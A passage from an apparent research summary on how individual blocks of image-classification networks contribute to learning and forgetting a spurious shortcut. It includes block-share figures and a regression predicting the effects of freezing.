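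| ConvNeXt-T | 76% | 136% | 2% | 3% |

No single block accounts for the whole effect on either measure. The blocks' shares for encoding add up to more than 100%, clearly in every network except VGG-11, because keeping any one of several blocks clean prevents much of the same damage. The shares for forgetting add up to far less than 100% because the other five blocks, training on clean data, compensate almost completely for one skewed block. In the grafting experiment, the shares were likewise too small when the researchers added parts and too large when they removed them.

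A layer's share of a behaviour depends on what the other layers have learned and can change between experiments, so testing layers one at a time is not a reliable way to divide the behaviour among them. Adding clean or skewed blocks in order from the input upwards produces shares that total 100%, but only because each share is defined as the increase over the previous total. In ResNet-18, the fifth block's share of encoding was 66% when tested alone and 16% when counted in order. The last block's share of forgetting rose from 0.3% to 76%.

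A block's contribution to encoding the shortcut can be negative. VGG-11 learned to classify hair colour from CelebA face photographs in which hair colour correlated with gender. Keeping the fifth block clean raised the error from 21.3% to 32.5%, which gives that block a contribution of −73%. Tsoy and Konstantinov suggest that the clean block was poorly suited to encoding the shortcut, so the other blocks mixed the shortcut with useful features and damaged those features.

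The method needs two versions of the data that differ only in the feature of interest, which are easy to make for a watermark but not for a broad ability such as grammar. Compensation can also still affect the results, as the forgetting figures show. Its advantage over freezing is that random weights, lost capacity and unequal training can't explain the results.

Tsoy and Konstantinov also tested whether their measures predict the effects of freezing. They trained three of the architectures on skewed versions of three datasets, first the output layer and then, briefly, the whole network. They then froze all the blocks except one and measured how much this recovered of the accuracy lost to the shortcut. A regression on the shares counted in order, with separate terms for the first and last blocks, explained 32% of the variation in 54 results. The shares were jointly significant (F = 4.07).

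That is a modest success, since adjusting for the seven predictors lowers the figure to about 22%, and the regression was fitted and judged on the same 54 results. Most of the variation in how well freezing worked therefore remains unexplained, even by measures that account for some of the interactions between blocks. The measures predicted the effect of lowering a block's learning rate better, explaining 54% of the variation, but were no use for predicting the effect of changing its weight decay.
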